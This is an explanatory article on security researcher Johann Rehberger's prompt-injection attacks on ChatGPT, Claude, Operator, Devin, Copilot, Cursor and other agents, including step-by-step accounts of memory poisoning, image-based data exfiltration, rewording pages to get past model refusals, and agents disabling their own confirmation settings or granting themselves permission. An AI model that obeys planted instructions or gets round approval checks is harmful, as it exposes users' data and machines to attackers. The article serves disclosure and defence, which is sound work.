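# Johann Rehberger's exploits of commercial AI agents and his warnings about them

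## Prompt injection and the attack on ChatGPT's memory, 2023 to September 2024

Johann Rehberger is a security researcher who attacks commercial AI products, reports the flaws to their makers, and publishes his findings on the blog Embrace The Red under the name wunderwuzzi. He specialises in red teaming, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weak points before outsiders do. According to the 2025 *Speaker Profile* from the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, he set up a red team in Microsoft's Azure Data division, built another at Uber, and later directed the one at the games company Electronic Arts.

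Rehberger's work on AI mostly concerns prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. According to *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a paper that collects his exploits up to that point, the company Preamble found the weakness first and told OpenAI in May 2022. The programmer Simon Willison named it that September after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model, for instance to extract the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. An attacker can also inject a prompt indirectly, by putting instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, a file or a code comment. The victim is then someone else, such as a user who asked for a summary of the page and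 doesn't know the instructions are there.

A language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of any web page it is reading as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection in databases. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. The telephone network once had a similar flaw, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. Control signals travelled on the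 same line as voices, so callers could whistle commands to the switch until a redesign in the 1980s gave the signals their own channel.

Developers can train a model to favour its instructions over anything it reads, or mark outside text as data. Both make a successful attack less likely, but neither guarantees protection. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as programmers can stop SQL injection. Rehberger had written a year earlier that it has no deterministic fix, meaning one that works every time by design. Their views aren't fully independent, since David C thanks Rehberger for discussions of the piece, but the argument rests on how the models work rather than on either man's authority.

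The harm from prompt injection depends on what the model's output can trigger. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a line telling the model to approve it. The result is a bad score, which a person may still catch. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can run commands or send requests, and the same trick does damage directly. In 2023 Rehberger showed that a web page could get ChatGPT to make a user's private repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub public, through a plugin called Chat with Code. OpenAI removed the plugin. An attacker could also steal a user's email through a plugin from the automation company Zapier, and the fix was to make the software ask the user before sending a message. Security people call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate powers and someone who lacks them tricks it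 into using them on his behalf.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An assistant that handles someone's email has all three, because it can read the inbox, receives text from any stranger who writes to that address, and can send mail. A stranger could therefore email a request to forward the owner's password-reset messages and have a fair chance of getting them.

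### The leak through images

In early 2023, ChatGPT could leak data through the images in its answers. When an answer referred to an image, the ChatGPT app fetched it from the server named in the image's address, which could also contain other text. Injected instructions could therefore make the model put parts of the conversation in an image address, and the app would send them to the attacker's server without a click from the user. Sending private data to a party who should not have it is called data exfiltration, and it was possible here because the app did not limit which servers it would contact.

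Rehberger reported the leak to OpenAI in early April 2023. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, credits Roman Samoilenko, who also found the leak and published a version of it the same month. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger lists eleven products in which he found and reported the flaw, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, Anthropic's Claude, Google Bard, Discord and GitHub Copilot Chat. He ranks it among the most common security faults in applications built on language models.

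OpenAI took eight months to respond with a fix. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* reported that Rehberger went public because he got no answer, but he mentions "lengthy discussions" with the company that April, so it probably wasn't completely silent. In December 2023 he gave a live demonstration in which he extracted a consenting victim's conversation. By the next day, the web version of ChatGPT had begun sending each image address to an OpenAI service and displaying the image only if the service classified the address as safe, as he described in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*.

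Willison found the design odd and noted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2023) that it would have been simpler to block all images from outside domains. Rehberger called the check a step in the right direction but found two faults in it. It still allowed some addresses on servers he controlled, under rules OpenAI did not publish, so small amounts of data could leak. The larger fault was that the app on the user's device had to request the check from OpenAI's service, and only the web app did. The iPhone app fetched images as before. Rehberger advised OpenAI to run the check entirely on its own servers, where it would cover every app. OpenAI did not do so at the time, and when it released ChatGPT apps for Android and macOS in 2024, both lacked the check.

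### Why memory made the leak last

Until then, the leak was limited because the injected text stayed in a single conversation. Long-term memory removed that limit. On 13 February 2024, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test with a small share of users. All subscribers to the paid Plus tier outside Europe and Korea had the feature by 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces "Memory" feature for ChatGPT Plus users* (2024), and OpenAI extended it to free and business users on 5 September. The feature was meant to save users from repeating themselves, for example about how they like their meeting notes.

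Rehberger examined how ChatGPT's memory feature worked and described his findings in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red in May 2024. The model writes a memory by calling a tool, much as it does to search the web. At the start of each new conversation, ChatGPT's software copies the stored memories into the system prompt, so the model receives them before the user types anything. Rehberger wanted to know whether text from a stranger could trigger the memory tool.

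Rehberger found that outside content could write to ChatGPT's memory by three routes. A Google document that the user referred to in a chat created a series of memories, one for each line of its instructions. An uploaded image did the same. Attacks through web browsing failed at first, and Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had barred the model from using tools once outside text had entered the conversation. Further tests showed that it had not. The model itself seemed to be refusing the instructions, and he could sometimes get round this, but not reliably. He could plant dozens of memories at once and erase every memory a user had. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) quoted a press account saying he had planted memories that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat.

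ChatGPT did not ask the user before storing any of this and only displayed a short notice, "Memory updated", afterwards. The fix in the Zapier case had required the user to confirm an outgoing email. OpenAI decided that a write to memory needed no such confirmation, although a false memory keeps affecting conversations long after a single email would have been sent.

False facts about a user are a nuisance and can serve a scam. Rehberger kept back a worse possibility, which he published that September in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A memory can hold an instruction as easily as a fact, and the instruction can be to use the image leak. The attack then runs as follows:

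1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that an attacker has prepared.
2. Text in it gets the model to call the memory tool and store an instruction to pass on whatever the user types and whatever ChatGPT answers.
3. The user closes the chat. The 2023 leak would have ended here, since the attacker's text was part of that conversation and no other.
4. The user opens a new chat, perhaps days later and on another subject. ChatGPT's software loads the stored memories into the prompt, the attacker's instruction among them.
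5. The model follows the instruction and adds an image reference to its answer. The macOS app fetches the image without asking whether the address is safe, and the attacker's server receives the exchange.

From then on, every conversation leaks until the user finds and deletes the entry or someone blocks the route by which the data leaves. Deleting the original chat does not help because, as OpenAI explains, a memory is separate from the conversation that produced it. The image can also be invisible, so a user who missed the one notice at infection would have little reason to look for the entry.

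Rehberger added that the planted instruction could, in principle, fetch new instructions from the attacker. That would make it a command and control channel, which attackers use to steer compromised machines. He demonstrated one at the Black Hat Europe conference later in 2024. In *Trust No AI* he classifies SpAIware as a loss of confidentiality, and another attack, in which a planted memory makes ChatGPT refuse every later request, as a loss of availability.

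### What OpenAI fixed

OpenAI treated Rehberger's two reports very differently. In May 2024 he reported that untrusted content could write memories. OpenAI closed the ticket as a "Model Safety Issue", meaning it did not consider the behaviour a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected on Embrace The Red that outsiders who can add to or delete a user's stored data have damaged its integrity, which is a security matter by any ordinary definition, and said he would like to understand the reasoning. OpenAI's reasons are not on record. It may have reasoned that a false memory does not by itself send data to anyone, and that a model that accepts malicious text needs better training.

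Rehberger's June report made that position hard to defend because it demonstrated the whole attack working, from the hostile web page to the continuous transmission of conversations to his server. In July the text he used stopped working, and he found a replacement. OpenAI released the fix in September, in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, and Rehberger presented the case at BSides Vancouver Island on 20 September. He followed the usual practice of responsible disclosure, reporting the flaw privately and withholding the spyware until OpenAI had released the fix.

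The fix stopped images from carrying data out of the macOS app to a third-party server. Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that OpenAI had not fixed the planting of memories, and that a website or document could still call the memory tool and store anything. He advised users to review their stored memories regularly, and to turn the feature off or use temporary chats if they preferred. CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT’s memory to expose a major security flaw* quotes OpenAI as calling prompt injection "an area of ongoing research".

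TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* carried the qualifier "might not be as bad as it sounds" in its headline, which was partly fair. The web version had included the link check since December 2023, the victim had to bring the hostile page or document into a chat, and Rehberger described a demonstration, with no report of real victims. The history still counts against OpenAI, which had known of the leak for seventeen months and had a partial remedy for nine of them. Rehberger had warned in December 2023 that each app would need the remedy separately, but OpenAI then shipped new apps without it and added a feature that made the leak much worse.

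Data theft and the planting of false memories both recurred. In August 2025 Rehberger reported, in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, that a hostile document could again send out a user's recent chat history and memories through gaps in the link check. He had reported those gaps in October 2024, and OpenAI had given him no update despite repeated requests. Also in August 2025, he found that the same persistence technique worked in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) got the live ChatGPT site to store a false memory in 24 of 25 manual attempts.

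OpenAI's strongest response so far again focuses on stopping data from leaving. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that turns off live web access, images in answers and several other features that could leak data. Business customers got it in February 2026, and personal accounts began getting it in June. Willison welcomed it on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) because it relies on fixed rules rather than a model's judgement, but he inferred that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined data thief. The setting does not stop injected text from reaching the model, and according to SecurityBrief UK it leaves memory unchanged.

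## Agents that operate a computer, October 2024 to July 2025

The attack on ChatGPT's memory used the few tools OpenAI had given the model, but on 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could use almost any program on a computer. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced the feature, called computer use, as a public beta for developers. Anthropic called it experimental and error-prone, and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

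Claude operates a computer through the developer's software, which sends it the user's request and a screenshot. Claude replies with an action, such as clicking, typing text or running a command. The software carries out the action and sends back the result, and this repeats until Claude considers the task finished. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, researchers trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and it learned to handle others. When it met an obstacle, it would correct itself and try again, though in one recorded demonstration it abandoned a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. On OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, about twice the next-best model's score but far below the 70 to 75% that people usually score.

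Developers had to supply the computer. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, tried Computer Use with a demo package from Anthropic that set up a Linux desktop in a container. A container is a kind of sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Claude could use a web browser and a command line inside the container. Instructions planted on a web page could therefore reach Claude through a screenshot, and Claude could act on them by running commands.

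### The first ZombAI

Within three days of the release, Rehberger had used a web page to take over a computer that Claude was operating. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* recounts how he set up a command and control server and put a program online that would connect any machine running it to that server. He then wrote a web page to get Claude to download and run the program. Security people call it remote code execution when an outsider gets a program of his choice to run on someone else's machine, and attackers often need a software flaw to achieve it.

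Claude followed instructions on the page on the first try and ran a command. But when Rehberger's early versions of the page instructed it to download the program through the command line, it refused, objecting to the untrusted address and the commands involved. He then considered how criminals trick ordinary users, and replaced the technical instructions with a simple request to download and launch a file, described as a support tool.

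Claude clicked the link in Firefox and downloaded the file. When it couldn't find the file in the downloads folder, it ran a search command and found it. It then made the file executable and ran it. Rehberger saw on his server that the machine had connected and was open to his commands. He named compromised AI-operated systems ZombAIs, after "zombie", the usual word for a computer under an attacker's remote control.

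The ordinary software all worked as intended. Firefox downloads files when its user clicks a link, and Linux runs programs when its user starts them. The attacker only had to persuade the user, in this case Claude, much as telephone fraudsters pose as technical support to talk someone into installing a program. Claude's caution also failed as a person's might. It balked at steps that looked like hacking but missed the same danger in an everyday request. The attacker's page gave no directions for finding the file or making it run, so Claude's persistence, which Anthropic had counted among its strengths, helped the attacker.

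This makes the weakness hard to repair. A programmer can stop an ordinary exploit by correcting the faulty code, but an attacker whom the model has refused can try another story. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) reported that same week that Claude had refused a planted document's instructions to delete a test system's files, then followed them when Martin reworked the text. Martin's employer, HiddenLayer, sells products that detect such attacks. Neither he nor Rehberger gave a success rate, so their demonstrations show that such an attack can work with little effort, but not how often it would.

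### Whether a warning is enough

Anthropic had told developers about this risk on the day of the release. Its documentation carried a red caution box, which Willison reproduced, stating that Claude will sometimes "follow commands found in content even if it conflicts with the user's instructions". In a further passage that Willison (2024) quoted the next day, Anthropic recommended four precautions:

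- running Claude on a dedicated virtual machine, which is a simulated computer kept apart from the real one
- limiting its access to sensitive data
- restricting its internet access to the sites it needs
- keeping a human involved in sensitive tasks

Anthropic had also trained the model on examples of prompt injection. Rehberger credited the company with being open about the danger and described the flaw as a design problem in AI agents generally.

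Anthropic released computer use early because it judged that the feature did not yet call for stricter safeguards under its safety policy. It also thought it was better to start dealing with the problems "before the stakes are too high" than to introduce the feature in a much more dangerous model.

Some people at OpenAI thought this careless. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024), updated the following January, reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed OpenAI's own agent. It also reported that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, had criticised Anthropic for releasing an agent without proper safeguards and suggested that people would have been much harder on OpenAI had it done the same. Landymore, in *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*, relayed a report in The Information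 that OpenAI employees were taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. These critics worked for a competitor, and OpenAI had itself released new ChatGPT apps that year with a data leak it already knew about. Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, had less of a stake. He noted that Anthropic had warned of exactly this attack, but he still found it "somewhat jarring" how easily Rehberger had carried it out.

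Of Anthropic's precautions, a short list of permitted sites would probably have blocked both Rehberger's page and the connection to his server. If a person had to approve each new program, they would have had a chance to stop the attack. A virtual machine would not have prevented the takeover, but it would have kept the attacker away from the developer's other files. The site list and the approvals, however, also remove much of the reason for having an agent, which is that it can browse freely and work unattended.

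A warning therefore seems adequate for developers trying out an experimental feature on a spare machine, and Anthropic released computer use to developers. A warning does much less for members of the public who use products built on the feature, since they may never see Anthropic's documentation. By 2025 Anthropic was asking developers to tell those people about the risks and get their consent. It has since added classifiers that scan screenshots for injected instructions, but Anthropic's *Computer use tool* still warns that Claude sometimes follows those instructions.

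### What Operator did not ask about

OpenAI released its agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. It used a browser on OpenAI's servers, so hijacking it did not give an attacker control of the user's computer. But users logged in to websites through that browser, and Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, advised them to start a fresh session for each task to keep Operator from accessing their earlier logins. He also expected people to find working attacks soon.

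OpenAI launched Operator with far more protection than Anthropic had at its own launch, and the *Operator System Card* (2025) gives figures for it. On 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, the model was susceptible 62% of the time without safeguards and 23% of the time in its final form. A second model monitored the screen and paused Operator if it flagged a possible injection. It caught 76 of 77 attempts collected from OpenAI's own testing. Operator also asked the user to confirm actions with real consequences, such as sending an email, and did so in 92% of the test cases that required it. OpenAI acknowledged that making such models robust against attackers was "still an open research problem".

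Rehberger paid for a month's subscription and looked for an action that Operator would take without asking for confirmation. Operator usually asked before it submitted a form, and nearly all his attempts to have it click "update" buttons failed. In one early test it changed his GitHub status without asking, but he could not repeat that. However, it hardly ever asked before typing. Its system prompt, which he had extracted in January, may explain why. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells the model to ask before the final step of a task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps. Typing into a text box looks like an intermediate step, but a web page can send text to its owner while the visitor is still typing, which leaves no final step for Operator to ask about.

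Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes how Rehberger exploited a gap in Operator's confirmations, which covered only some of the ways data could leave. He put instructions in a GitHub issue, a kind of bug report that strangers can file on most projects, and asked Operator to look into it. The instructions directed Operator to a website where the user was logged in. Operator copied private details from the account page and typed them into a page that Rehberger controlled, which sent them to his server. He obtained the private email address of a test account on the forum Hacker News, and an address and phone number from Booking.com. Neither site was at fault. Operator had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

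OpenAI's high detection score is compatible with this result. The score measured how well the monitor detected attacks that testers had already tried, but an attacker can keep changing his text until the monitor misses it. Rehberger also set off the monitor, but he refined his text, waited a few days, and often succeeded when he tried again.

He sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before he published them in February. The attack stopped working roughly two weeks after his report, although he never learned what OpenAI had changed. OpenAI had responded much more slowly to the image leak in 2023. He expected other ways around the safeguards to remain, and compared agents to employees who might turn against their company. He also thought the confirmations were necessary and would keep Operator from ever working fully on its own. His results apply to the first version of Operator, since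 OpenAI (2025) replaced the underlying model in May.

### An old scam for a new victim

By then Rehberger had gone back to Claude to try a scam that criminals were already using on people, called ClickFix. In a ClickFix attack, a web page shows a message that something is broken or that visitors must prove they are human. When the visitor clicks a button, the page secretly copies a command to the clipboard. It then shows instructions to open a terminal, the window for typing commands, and to paste and run the copied command. Because the visitor runs the command, the attack gets past the browser's protections.

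At a workshop in San Francisco on 15 May 2025, Rehberger showed a version of ClickFix for AI agents, which Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* describes. His page included a picture of the terminal's icon to show the agent where to click. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one in the ZombAIs test, followed the steps and ran the command. Nearly all his variations of the page worked, but Claude sometimes refused. Rehberger suspected that Anthropic had trained it to hand "are you human" checks back to the user. The refusals almost disappeared after he reworded the page to look less like such a check. As in October, Claude's caution depended on how the request looked, even though its effect was the same.

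Rehberger recommended safeguards outside the model, including isolation, limits on network access and monitoring of the machine. He added that people often forget an isolated machine may still hold passwords, access keys or source code. Running the agent in a virtual machine, as Anthropic advised, therefore protects only what the developer keeps off that machine.

### Two answers to the image leak

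In December 2024 Rehberger published the outcomes of two more reports of the image leak he had found in ChatGPT, to which the vendors had reacted very differently.

Anthropic fixed the leak in Claude's iPhone app, as Rehberger announced in a post that Willison (2024) quoted on 17 December. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* shows that Anthropic had closed the same leak in Claude in 2023, so the company should have known to look for it. Anthropic had repeated OpenAI's mistake of fixing one app and releasing another with the old flaw.

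*Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes Rehberger's weeks of correspondence with Elon Musk's company xAI, which did not accept that its chatbot, Grok, had a problem. Grok could leak conversations through images in the iPhone app of the social network X. xAI first said that it couldn't reproduce the leak. Some weeks later Rehberger's demonstration stopped working, and he found another that worked. Three volunteers tried it on their own accounts, and it leaked data from all three at the first attempt. xAI replied that the flaw had no practical impact and closed all his reports as "Informational". Rehberger granted that the severity of the leak was debatable, but he considered exposing people's messages and internet addresses a vulnerability.

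While they were corresponding, xAI made the flaw worse by adding each user's name, handle and region to Grok's system prompt. An attack could now always steal at least those details, and it could also target a specific user. Rehberger prepared a document about Einstein that Grok summarised correctly for other people, but the summary he received gave Einstein's birthplace as Seattle. He praised the fact that injected text could not trigger Grok's image generator, the only tool he tested.

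Willison (2024) concluded in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that xAI didn't seem to be taking the problem seriously. Rehberger's post drew a lot of attention, and a day or two after he published it, xAI changed the app so that the first image address in an answer no longer carried the chat history or the user's name. The app still loaded images from any server, and Rehberger thought data might leak later in the conversation. In January 2025 xAI released a separate Grok app for the iPhone, which had the same leak.

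## The Month of AI Bugs, August 2025

By the summer of 2025 Rehberger had waited months for answers from some companies and argued with others over whether his findings were flaws. In August he began publishing such cases daily, along with cases where vendors had responded well. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says the project aims to raise awareness of security flaws in AI agents, mainly coding agents, and to expose unresponsive vendors so that they act sooner. The format follows earlier "month of bugs" campaigns, in which security researchers published a flaw a day, for instance in web browsers.

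Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 27 of which cover fifteen named products. Four posts are about the code editor Windsurf, and several other products have three each.

### Why coding agents are exposed

A coding agent writes and tests software for a developer. It has to read a lot of material written by strangers, such as borrowed source code, bug reports and web pages, and it has to run commands to test programs. It also often works where there are passwords and access keys, which software needs to reach databases and online services. An attacker who gets text into what the agent reads may be able to run commands and steal those passwords and keys.

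In Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), the slides of a talk he gave at the CCC's congress that December, Rehberger sorts these agents by where they run. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor run on the developer's own computer, so a hijacked agent can reach whatever else is on it. Devin, Google's Jules and OpenHands run on a machine in the cloud. That protects the developer's computer, but users still give these agents keys and code, and may leave them to work alone. For example, a user can give Devin a task through the chat program Slack, then do something else.

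Rehberger calls the pattern behind most of the August attacks the AI Kill Chain, and it has three links:

1. Prompt injection: the agent reads text that an attacker has planted in a web page, file or bug report.
2. Confused deputy: the model treats that text as part of its task and tries to use its tools for the attacker, with the powers its user gave it.
3. Automatic tool invocation: the software around the model carries out the action without asking anyone.

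Willison (2025) writes in *The Summer of Johann* that the lethal trifecta inspired the name "Kill Chain". The trifecta describes how data gets stolen, while the Kill Chain also covers any other damage a tool can do. Vendors have the best chance of stopping an attack at the last step, where ordinary software can require a person's approval. In many of the August cases, that requirement was missing or the agent could bypass it.

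### Cursor's diagrams

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can draw diagrams in its chat window from short text descriptions written in a format called Mermaid. Rehberger found that such a diagram could include an image from an outside server.

In Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, Rehberger describes an attack in which a developer asks Cursor to explain a source file that contains an attacker's instructions. The agent searches the project for access keys and draws a diagram with an image whose address contains them. When Cursor fetches the image, it sends the keys to the attacker's server. In a second demonstration, Rehberger stole information Cursor had stored about the developer. The developer can't watch the data being written out because the diagram appears only when it is finished.

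This was the same kind of image leak as ChatGPT's, but in a feature where few people would have looked for it. Cursor's developers had let diagrams contact any server without the user's consent. Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 June 2025. The developers resolved it by 7 July and released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July, and he thanked them for acting promptly. The flaw received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. But the first repair was either incomplete or did not last. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), a second entry from 3 October, describes a leak through images in diagrams in versions up to 1.6.

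### Copilot's control over its own permissions

GitHub Copilot's agent mode in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code needed the developer's approval to run a command. It could create or change project files without approval, and it saved the changes straight to disk. One of these files held the editor's settings, including an experimental setting, present in the standard version, that turned off all confirmation requests.

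An attacker therefore needed only to get Copilot to change that setting. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the change took effect at once, and Copilot would then run any command in the planted text. Rehberger first had it open the calculator, the traditional harmless way to show that an attacker can start a program. He then had it connect the computer to his command and control server, which made the machine a ZombAI. The weakness affected Windows, macOS and Linux.

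The approval step itself worked, but Microsoft made the mistake of letting the agent change the setting that controlled it. Rehberger found the same mistake in the coding agent Amp. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reports that he also found it in Amazon's editor Kiro, which he tested on the day it came out. The last post of the series, Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, presents a demonstration virus that could spread between developers' coding agents through shared code, using flaws that the vendors had already fixed.

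Rehberger reported the Copilot flaw on 29 June. Microsoft reproduced it, told him some weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August security update as CVE-2025-53773. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it independently. Rehberger wanted a person to approve every change to a file, not just to this setting, because an agent could also gain powers by editing other files in the project, including a second agent's settings. In a November post reproduced on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, Marzuk announced that he had bypassed Microsoft's fix and that Microsoft had released another.

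### Devin's open door

Cognition sells Devin as an AI software engineer that works on its own machine in the cloud. Rehberger paid $500 for 30 days of access and wrote three posts about what he found.

Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes an attack much like Rehberger's October 2024 attack on Claude. He asked Devin to look into a GitHub issue that linked to a support tool on his web page. Devin followed the link, downloaded the program and tried to run it. When the system refused permission, Devin granted itself permission and tried again, and the machine connected to Rehberger's server. In some early tests Devin soon cancelled the program, but this gave little protection because the server could collect the machine's secrets within milliseconds of the connection.

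The second post, Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, is about the keys and passwords that users store with Devin for its work. Devin had unrestricted internet access by default, and Rehberger got the secrets out through its command line, its browser and images in its chat window. He also tried the trick that OpenAI had blocked in Operator, and Devin pasted access tokens for Slack and the project tracker Jira into a stranger's web page. He could not leak data through the previews that Slack fetches for links in messages, apparently because Cognition had turned previews off for Devin's messages.

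For the third post, Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Rehberger read Devin's system prompt and found a tool that makes a program on Devin's machine reachable from the public internet. Cognition meant it for showing users a website under construction. Rehberger's page got Devin to publish the machine's files instead and send him the address. Devin refused at first, so he reworked the attack until it no longer looked suspicious. The attack included all three links of the Kill Chain: Devin read a hostile page, took on the attacker's task, and used a powerful tool that no person had to approve.

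Rehberger reported all this to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days but left his questions about fixes unanswered for more than 120 days, and he then published his findings. He had advised Cognition to block outgoing connections by default and to have users approve sensitive actions through a channel outside the chat that the model cannot control. No fix is on record. *Devin Agent Security Risks*, an undated rating by the security company Adversa AI, describes Devin as still acting without approval for each step by default.

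Rehberger contrasted Anthropic, which had started Claude Code with a few core abilities and a human in the loop, with other developers, who gave their agents every ability and hoped nothing would go wrong. He clearly preferred Anthropic's approach, but it also had gaps.

### Lists of harmless commands

Users tire of approving every command an agent runs, so vendors exempt commands they consider harmless. In Claude Code, these included several that look up a website's internet address from its name. A lookup sends the name across the internet, and an attacker who runs the server that answers can read it. A hijacked Claude Code could therefore leak an access key by putting it in the name. Rehberger found the list of exempt commands in the program's code. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* that he felt lazy and asked Claude which ones could be abused, and Claude identified the right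 ones.

He told Anthropic about the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, on 26 May. The company rated it as high severity and reported a fix on 6 June.

Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud division AWS, had a worse entry on its list, a command for finding files. AWS had classed it as read-only, although it can also start other programs. Planted text could therefore make the agent run anything on the developer's computer. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger reported this on 4 July and AWS fixed it on 17 July, without announcing the fix. AWS then asked him to hold his post for four weeks while it arranged a CVE, but in the end declined to issue one because the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger couldn't tell what AWS meant, and the explanation is hard to reconcile with his demonstration, in which a developer only had to ask about a file containing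 the attacker's text.

AWS later informed its customers in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin of 7 October that lists the fixes. In it, AWS names the Month of AI Bugs and thanks Embrace The Red. AWS writes that the attack needs "intentional access to a malicious file". The developer does open the file on purpose, but without knowing that it is malicious.

Restricting an agent to certain websites can fail in the same way. Willison notes that OpenAI's cloud agent Codex offered a list of permitted sites that included a Microsoft domain where anyone, including an attacker, can rent a server.

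Throughout the series, Rehberger complains that vendors rely too much on the model doing the right thing. His posts also repeatedly show vendors putting few limits on where an agent can send data and letting it take risky actions without a person's approval. These faults make each other worse. For example, Devin's model refused to publish its files, but once Rehberger had got past that refusal, there was no approval step or limit on outgoing traffic to stop it.

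### The tally

The outcomes for ten of the products were as follows.

| Product | Type of harm | Status at publication | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Data exfiltration | No fix announced | |
| Cursor | Data exfiltration | Fixed, with a CVE | Second CVE in October 2025 |
| Amp | Command execution, data exfiltration | Fixed | |
| Devin | Remote code execution, data exfiltration | Unfixed | No fix on record |
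| Claude Code | Data exfiltration | Fixed, with a CVE | |
| GitHub Copilot | Remote code execution | Fixed, with a CVE | Bypassed and fixed again by November 2025 |
| Google Jules | Remote control, data exfiltration | Invisible instructions unfixed | Same weakness in Google's Antigravity |
| Amazon Q | Remote code execution, data exfiltration | Fixed, without a CVE | AWS bulletin in October 2025 |
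| Windsurf | Data exfiltration, lasting through memory | No fix announced | Similar flaws in Antigravity |
| Kiro | Code execution | Fixed | Further flaw fixed by June 2026 |

Willison thought vendors had mostly left flaws unfixed when fixing them would have made the product much less useful. That fits Devin's unrestricted internet access, but it doesn't explain why Cognition left the image leak unfixed, since a chat window can work without loading images from unknown servers.

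In Google's case the weakness came from the model. Gemini follows instructions written in invisible characters, so a user can check a bug report, find nothing wrong and pass the hidden attack to Jules. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says Rehberger reported this behaviour in February 2024 and its effect on Jules in May 2025. Google accepted the first report as a valid bug, but the attack still worked on 15 August, after Jules had left its test phase.

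Amazon Q had the same problem because it used Anthropic's models, which also read invisible text. In *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, on Embrace The Red, Rehberger writes that he understood Anthropic did not intend to change this. Each company building on Claude therefore had to do its own filtering. AWS reported the problem resolved on 8 August.

Windsurf's flaws spread to another product after a report went unanswered. Rehberger reported several flaws to Windsurf's makers in May 2025. On 1 August, the security company HiddenLayer told them about a similar leak, which worked even when the user had switched off automatic execution. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) records no reply by 17 October. Google had meanwhile paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's code, and built its editor Antigravity on it. When Antigravity came out late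 that year, Rehberger tested his old findings on it. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five security problems, including data leaks inherited from Windsurf. Google then listed known issues publicly and said it was working on fixes.

Similar vulnerabilities also reappeared in Kiro. AWS's August 2025 fix made Kiro ask before changing its own settings, but only in "Supervised" mode. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), published in June, reported that in versions before 0.11, planted instructions could still get Kiro to write to files that cause commands to run. In July, Fishbein (2026) described research with Eran Segal in which a web page got Kiro to rewrite the file listing its outside tools and thereby run an attacker's code. Each fix had blocked particular attacks, but Kiro could still write to files that affected what it was able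 to do.

### How much the series proves

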